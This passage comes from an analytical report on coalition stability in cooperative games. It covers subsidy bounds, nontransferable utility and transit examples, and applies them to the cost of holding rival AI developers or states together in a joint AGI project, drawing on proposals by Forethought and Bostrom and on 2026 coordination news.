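- If the others would break up, any pair expects to win 100. Each firm must receive 50, so the firms need 300, or three times the prize, while √6 is about 2.45.
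- If the others would stay together, a pair expects nothing, three firms expect 50, and four or more expect 100. Groups of four then determine the payments, and 25 per firm is enough. The total is 150, which is well within the bound.

The √n bound still holds if every departing coalition expects the others to group themselves in the way that is worst for it, provided that merging never lowers the merging coalitions' combined value while the others stay as they are. When the players outside S ∪ T are arranged in the way that is worst for S ∪ T, S and T earn at least as much together as they would separately, and separately each earns at least its own worst-case value. The worst-case value w therefore satisfies w(S ∪ T) ≥ w(S) + w(T), and the proof still works.

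In *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, Bloch and van den Nouweland prove that this pessimistic rule is the only one that generates superadditive games. With positive externalities, the worst case is that the others break up, so the bound applies to the γ-core. With negative externalities, the worst case is that the others stay together, so the bound applies to the δ-core. The bound also applies to the α-core. For example, if S can guarantee itself 10 whatever the others do, and T can guarantee itself 20, they can guarantee 30 together by acting as they would have separately.

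For other expectations, the best-partition version of the theorem still holds, but its base may be a total that the players cannot earn. In the first example with a subsidy of 35, the best partition according to the expected values is three single players at 45 each, for a total of 135. The ratio is then 1, although the players can never earn more than 100 together.

### When members cannot pass value to each other

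All the games so far have had transferable utility. Aumann and Peleg introduced games with nontransferable utility in 1960. In these games, each coalition has a set of possible outcomes instead of a single value, and each outcome lists a payoff for every member. A coalition blocks a proposal if it has an outcome that all its members strictly prefer.

*Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* gives an example with players x, y and z. If x and y work together, x gets 2 and y gets 1. If y and z work together, y gets 2 and z gets 1. If z and x work together, z gets 2 and x gets 1. Suppose anyone left out gets 0, and all three together can only choose one of these pairings. The core is then empty. If x and y form the pair, for example, y would rather work with z to get 2 instead of 1, and z would agree in order to get 1 instead of 0.

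If the players could transfer value, each pair would earn 3 and so would all three together. Stability would require a total of 4.5, and so a subsidy of 1.5. Without transfers, giving z a benefit worth 1 while x and y work together is enough. The payoffs to x, y and z are then 2, 1 and 1, and z no longer gains by joining y. The subsidy is smaller because y cannot offer z a share of the 2 that y would get.

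However, this 1 is measured on z's own scale. If we counted z's utility in units half the size, the benefit would be 2, although the game would be the same. Without a common unit such as money, the sum of the players' benefits is not a meaningful total subsidy.

The known theorems are also less useful here. Scarf proved in 1967 that a version of the balancedness condition guarantees a nonempty core, but Billera showed in 1970 that the core can be nonempty without it. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2025) note in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* that these results rely on topological arguments and, unlike linear programming duality, do not provide an algorithm. The closed formula from which the √n proof starts is therefore unavailable.

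Bachrach and colleagues also left this case for future work, and we found no later definition or bound. Martínez Mori and Toriello do suggest how to include a subsidy in their model, where players pool resources to produce public goods. The payer would increase the grand coalition's budget by a fixed amount or percentage, which avoids adding up utilities.

Their motivating example is a transit agency with three riders who pay $1 each. Riders 2 and 3 can use a long bus line, A, or a short one, B, but rider 1 can use only A. Suppose $1 buys one bus an hour on A or three on B, and riders care only about how many buses they can use. If riders 2 and 3 left with their $2, they could have six buses an hour on B. The agency can match this without a subsidy by spending $1.50 on each line, which also gives rider 1 more than the one bus an hour that $1 would buy. If the agency runs only line A, it needs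 $6 to give riders 2 and 3 six buses an hour, so the subsidy is $3.

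## The price of keeping rival AI developers or states in one project

Rival AI developers, or the states behind them, could build advanced AI together instead of racing each other. A single project could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing its lead to a competitor. But some of its members might do better by leaving to form a smaller group, just as any two of the three developers could.

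The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the research organisation Forethought have each published a detailed design for such a project. Neither uses the cost of stability. The application to AI in this section is this report's own, and its values are hypothetical.

### Designs for a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, proposes that nine states found a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Five of the founders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, and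 large companies could buy in later.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 23% would be for sale to later members, and the last 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Profits and votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty attached to the note includes only the first requirement.

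The draft treaty has no exit clause, but it sets out how the project would treat countries outside it. A country stays in good standing if it does not attack members and does not train models using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without permission. It then receives part of the profits and can trade in AI products. Any other outside country loses all AI-related trade. A member could therefore leave and keep some benefits if it followed these rules, but if it left to build its own AGI it would face an embargo, which works like an exit penalty. For most countries, the benefits kept after leaving would be small. Half of the reserved 10% of equity is divided equally, so if 190 countries qualified, each would receive about 0.03% of the equity, plus a share of the other half based on its population.

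In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes relying on ordinary company law instead of a new treaty organisation. In one version, a single publicly traded company in the United States develops AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world buy its shares. No country could own more than a set share of the company, such as 20%. All shares would earn profits, but some would carry 1 vote and others 10 or 1,000.

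An investor who left this company by selling shares would take no chips or staff away. The members who matter for the cost of stability are the rival developers that the company would have to absorb. Bostrom suggests that governments could give the company subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. The subsidies would increase what the members can divide, and the chip restrictions would reduce what they could earn by leaving. In another version, several such companies compete, and these measures do not apply.

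Bostrom compares this model with two others. One is a "CERN for AGI", a laboratory that several states would run and control jointly, like the particle physics centre near Geneva. He does not specify its votes, profit shares or exit terms. He expects it to need a great deal of government money and to struggle to keep secrets with staff from so many countries.

The other model is Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. Member countries were its shareholders and earned a return on their investment. Each country's votes depended on its investment and its use of the system, although some decisions needed a supermajority and one of Intelsat's two boards gave every country one vote. Forethought's design also draws heavily on Intelsat.

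### Coordination in late 2026

By early December 2026, developers and governments had taken several steps toward coordination, but these fell well short of a joint project.

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, with limited exemptions from antitrust law, and governments to seek an agreement with China. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then been working together on safety for several weeks.

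The legal position is unclear. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. US antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that existing guidance on sharing information about cyber threats does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.

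Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with principles for legislation. Under these, regulators could block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would prevent a model from immediately building its own successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

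At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But OpenAI does not want the developers to merge. Its leaders favour a competitive market "in which many companies can succeed", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

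On 3 December, US officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. In November, the two presidents met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no breakthrough. They also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,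 Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the meeting.

All these steps leave the developers separate, whereas a joint project would pool their chips and staff. The cost of stability could also be applied to a pact to slow down, where the joint value is the danger avoided. However, a developer that leaves such a pact gains an advantage over those that stay, so what it can earn depends on how many do.

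### Five equal developers

Suppose five equal developers would earn 100 together. Each must then receive at least the highest value per member that a group of any size could earn. The subsidy depends on what the smaller groups could do:

| Assumption about AI development | Value of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 developers | Smallest subsidy | Output lost in a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to pooled compute keep rising | 5, 15, 35, 65, 100 | 0 | 30 |
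| Returns fall after the third developer | 5, 20, 60, 85, 100 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Three developers can gain a large lead | 0, 10, 85, 95, 100 | 41.7 | 5 |
| A lead is decisive, so any three take everything | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 66.7 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the smaller group with the highest value per member leaves and that the remaining developers stay together.

In the first row, each developer who joins adds more than the one before. This could happen if the best model comes from the largest training run, so that chips are worth more in one project than in two. Forethought wants its project to fund training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. A group of four could earn 16.25 per member, compared with 20 in the full group, so nobody has a reason to leave. The project could lose up to 18.75 to bureaucracy before a group of four would do better by itself.

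In the second row, three developers already have most of the chips and talent they can use. The fourth adds 25 and the fifth adds 15. A group of four could earn 21.25 per member, so all five need 106.25 in total to stay together. The subsidy of 6.25 is worth paying for the output alone, because a split would reduce output by 10.

The third row describes a race with a threshold that three developers can reach together but two cannot. A group of three earns almost as much as all five. Each of its members could earn 28.3, so the total rises to 141.7. The payer would spend 41.7 to save 5 in output, which makes sense only if avoiding a race between the two groups is worth at least another 36.7 to the payer.

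In the fourth row, whoever gains the lead takes the whole prize, as in a majority vote among five equal members. Keeping all five developers together takes a subsidy of 66.7, which adds nothing to output. That subsidy is close to the most that five developers could need, since 80 is enough in any superadditive game with five players.

Forethought wants a joint project partly because a large lead would give the project's members time to slow down. But if a lead is that valuable, it is also valuable to three members who could gain one without the other two. The stronger this reason for a single project, the more the project may cost to hold together. A project whose main advantage is the size of its training runs needs a much smaller subsidy.

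Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the joint value were also $1 trillion, the subsidies in the last three rows would be $62.5 billion, $417 billion and $667 billion. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the value of a successful project could be very different from the cost of a training run.

### A leader and a member nobody can replace

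Suppose one developer is ahead of the others and needs only one partner to win the prize of 100, while the four followers can win without the leader only if they all unite. The subsidy is then 75, because the leader must receive 75 and each follower 25, for a total of 175. This could describe a developer that has the best models but is short of chips or electricity, which any of the others could supply. If the followers could communicate only through the leader, they could not unite, and no subsidy would be necessary.

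Amodei wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). US companies may therefore resemble the equal developers in the table, while a project with both US and Chinese developers might have a leader. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress is fast enough.

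Suppose nobody can produce anything without one particular member, such as the only supplier of a machine that every advanced chip requires. That member has a veto, so no subsidy is necessary.

Chokepoints may not last. Forethought lists threats that chip-supplying countries could use to bring the United States into a joint project, such as refusing to sell it the lithography machines that print advanced chips. If another member learned to make these machines, the first supplier would lose its veto. Without a veto player, the subsidy in a five-member contest for a single prize would rise from 0 to at least 25.

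A veto over a project's decisions differs from control of a chokepoint. In Forethought's design, the United States holds 52% of the votes and could pass ordinary decisions alone. It could also block major decisions, because all the others together hold only 48%, but it could not pass them alone. All nine founders together hold 67%, just over two thirds, and any four of them could block a decision by withholding their agreement.

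The US veto would make a subsidy unnecessary if the members only had to divide a prize by these rules. But the rules apply only inside the project, so they do not stop the other founders from leaving with their chip factories, or the United States from leaving to build AGI alone.

Intelsat illustrates the difference between having a veto inside a project and being indispensable to its work. Bostrom reports that the United States dominated Intelsat's first phase and that other countries gained power later. A member with more than half the votes has a veto under majority rule, and a member with more than a third has one when decisions need two thirds. But votes inside Intelsat did not make the United States indispensable to satellite communications. The Soviet Union developed a rival system, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries, and several countries launched their own national or regional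 satellites.

### Who could pay

If the members are companies in one country, their government could pay the subsidy. It might not need to spend much if it can also decide which companies may merge. Suppose it allowed all five developers to form one project but prohibited smaller mergers. Any developer that left would then have to work alone. In a superadditive game, the total that developers could earn alone never exceeds the joint value, so no subsidy would be necessary in any row of the table.

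This would require the government to protect a monopoly. Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has objected to a milder proposal for regulation with an antitrust exemption, saying it "sure sounds like moat-digging". Customers could also face higher prices, which the values in the table do not include.

States have no government above them to pay the subsidy or collect a levy from those that leave. The most plausible outside payers are states that have no leading developers of their own but would still suffer from a dangerous race. If 190 such states shared a subsidy of 41.7, each would pay an average of about 0.2% of the joint value, but each would prefer the others to pay. In Forethought's design, countries outside the project instead receive equity in return for not training large models.

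The members may not need an outside payer if they count the danger they avoid by staying together. In the third row, suppose each of the five values the safety of a single project at 8.3 and would lose that benefit if any group left. The joint value is then 141.7 instead of 100, and an equal split is stable without a subsidy. The payments in the table therefore apply to developers who care only about their earnings or who do not believe that a race is dangerous. One member who ignores the danger can make a payment necessary again, but only if enough others would leave with it.

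Private investors could also supply money, as in Bostrom's model, but they expect a return, which comes out of the project's earnings. Their money therefore helps pay for the project but does not act as a subsidy unless they accept less than they could earn elsewhere.

### Payment for security and control

Even a payer who can afford the subsidy may be unable to give a state what it wants. Bostrom thinks China might pursue its own AGI even if it owned a large stake in a US company and trusted the United States to respect its property. If the United States restricted sales of the most capable systems, dividends from that stake would not restore China's military position.

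An outsider also cannot increase some benefits. A foundation can raise the money in a project from 100 to 141.7, but nobody can raise the total votes above 100%. If the members want control and any three of them can take it, some group of three could do better under every division of the votes. The outsider would have to offer something else that the members value as much.

Bostrom's share classes let members trade some control for money. Suppose a company has 99 shares with 1 vote each and one share with 1,000. The owner of that share has 91% of the votes but only 1% of the profits, so the company can offer the other 99% to members who care more about money. This could keep companies and smaller states in the project, but it does not help when two rivals both want control.

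A better reply is to give members protection. In Forethought's design, half of the project's data centres are outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder also holds part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and unlocking them requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These protections are easier to share than votes, because giving one country a kill switch does not take it away from another.

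But they also lower the value of the project to everyone, because every additional country that can switch off the data centres could do so by mistake or to demand a larger share. If such interruptions reduced the joint value in the first row from 100 to 75, for example, while a group of four could avoid them and still earn 65, the five would need a subsidy of 6.25 instead of none.

This kind of protection seems most useful against the fear of being excluded or attacked, which may matter more to a rival state than profits. It would do little for a state that wants to dominate others. Bostrom thinks even great powers might step back from their own projects if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race carried an extreme risk to everyone, but he does not expect shares alone to persuade them now.

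### Outside options that change within months

The payer also needs to know what every group could earn by leaving. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in the current race, so a payment that is enough when the members sign may be too small a few months later. If the values in the table's second row changed to those in the third, the required subsidy would rise from 6.25 to 41.7, with the joint value still at 100.

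Small errors in estimating what groups could earn can also change the subsidy considerably. In the third row, suppose the payer knows every value except what three developers could earn together, which may be anything from 60 to 90. At 60, groups of four determine the subsidy, which is 18.75. At 90, each developer must receive 30, and the subsidy is 50. A payer who offers 50 is sure to offer enough but may spend up to 31.25 more than necessary.

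Members also have a reason to improve their alternatives to the project, or to make them look better. In this example, once three developers could earn more than 71.25 by leaving, every further 3 points they could earn raise the subsidy by 5. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to build up their own programme, an "Airbus for AGI", to persuade the United States to join an international project. If they built one, keeping them in the project would also require a larger subsidy.

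Better measurement could help with the first problem. OpenAI has proposed shared tests of capability, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Both would help a payer assess each developer more accurately. But neither would show what three developers could earn by combining their chips and staff, because no such group exists to test.

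Another reply is to rely on the upper bound and budget 80 for the five developers. Bounds are more useful for setting a budget than for writing a contract, however, because the members must still divide the money so that no group could earn more by leaving. If the leader needs only one partner, an equal split of 180 gives each developer 36, so the leader and one follower receive 72 together and would leave to earn 100.

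The contract could instead let members renegotiate their shares at fixed intervals. Forethought's treaty is interim and would be replaced within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. In a race where six weeks matter, members would have to revise their payments far more often. Frequent revisions would keep the subsidy close to the minimum but would give members more occasions to threaten to leave.

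### Promises of payment

A subsidy works only if the members believe they will receive it. If they see only a 50% chance of payment, the promised subsidy must double, here from 41.7 to 83.3, as with an exit penalty. An AI project could take years, and a later government may not honour an earlier one's promise.

The members must also trust whoever hosts the project. In the first row of the table, the five developers need no subsidy, and an equal split gives the four outside the host country 80 between them. Those four could earn 65 by leaving. If they think there is more than an 18.75% chance that the host will seize the project and leave them with nothing, they expect less than 65 from staying and would do better on their own. Forethought and Bostrom both design safeguards against the United States taking over the project's data centres.

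Bostrom's suggestions range from public pledges and treaties to data centres in several countries. He also describes a technical safeguard in which several countries use cryptographic keys to send regular messages to the data centres, which shut down if too few arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the project. This makes seizure less attractive because the host would control machines that no longer run. It works only if the host cannot remove the mechanism first.

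Widespread ownership may also discourage the host country from breaking its promise by seizing the project. If influential people in the host country own shares, they would lose money from a seizure and have a reason to oppose it. This argument is weaker if the host's leaders believe AGI will give them a decisive military advantage, since the shareholders' losses would be small by comparison.

The payer faces a similar problem, because a member might accept the money and secretly continue its own project. Amodei warns that any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with secret violations. Members of Forethought's project would accept oversight of their large training runs, but governments may find even much simpler checks difficult. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need domestic rules requiring companies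 to report serious incidents before they could reliably warn each other.

Paying in instalments reduces the risk on both sides. If the payer spreads 41.7 evenly over five years and discovers a secret project after six months, it has lost only about 4.2. The members can leave if the payments stop. But each instalment must outweigh what a group could gain by leaving at that point, and this gain may be greatest just before the project succeeds. After the last instalment, the payer has nothing left to offer a group that could still do better on its own.
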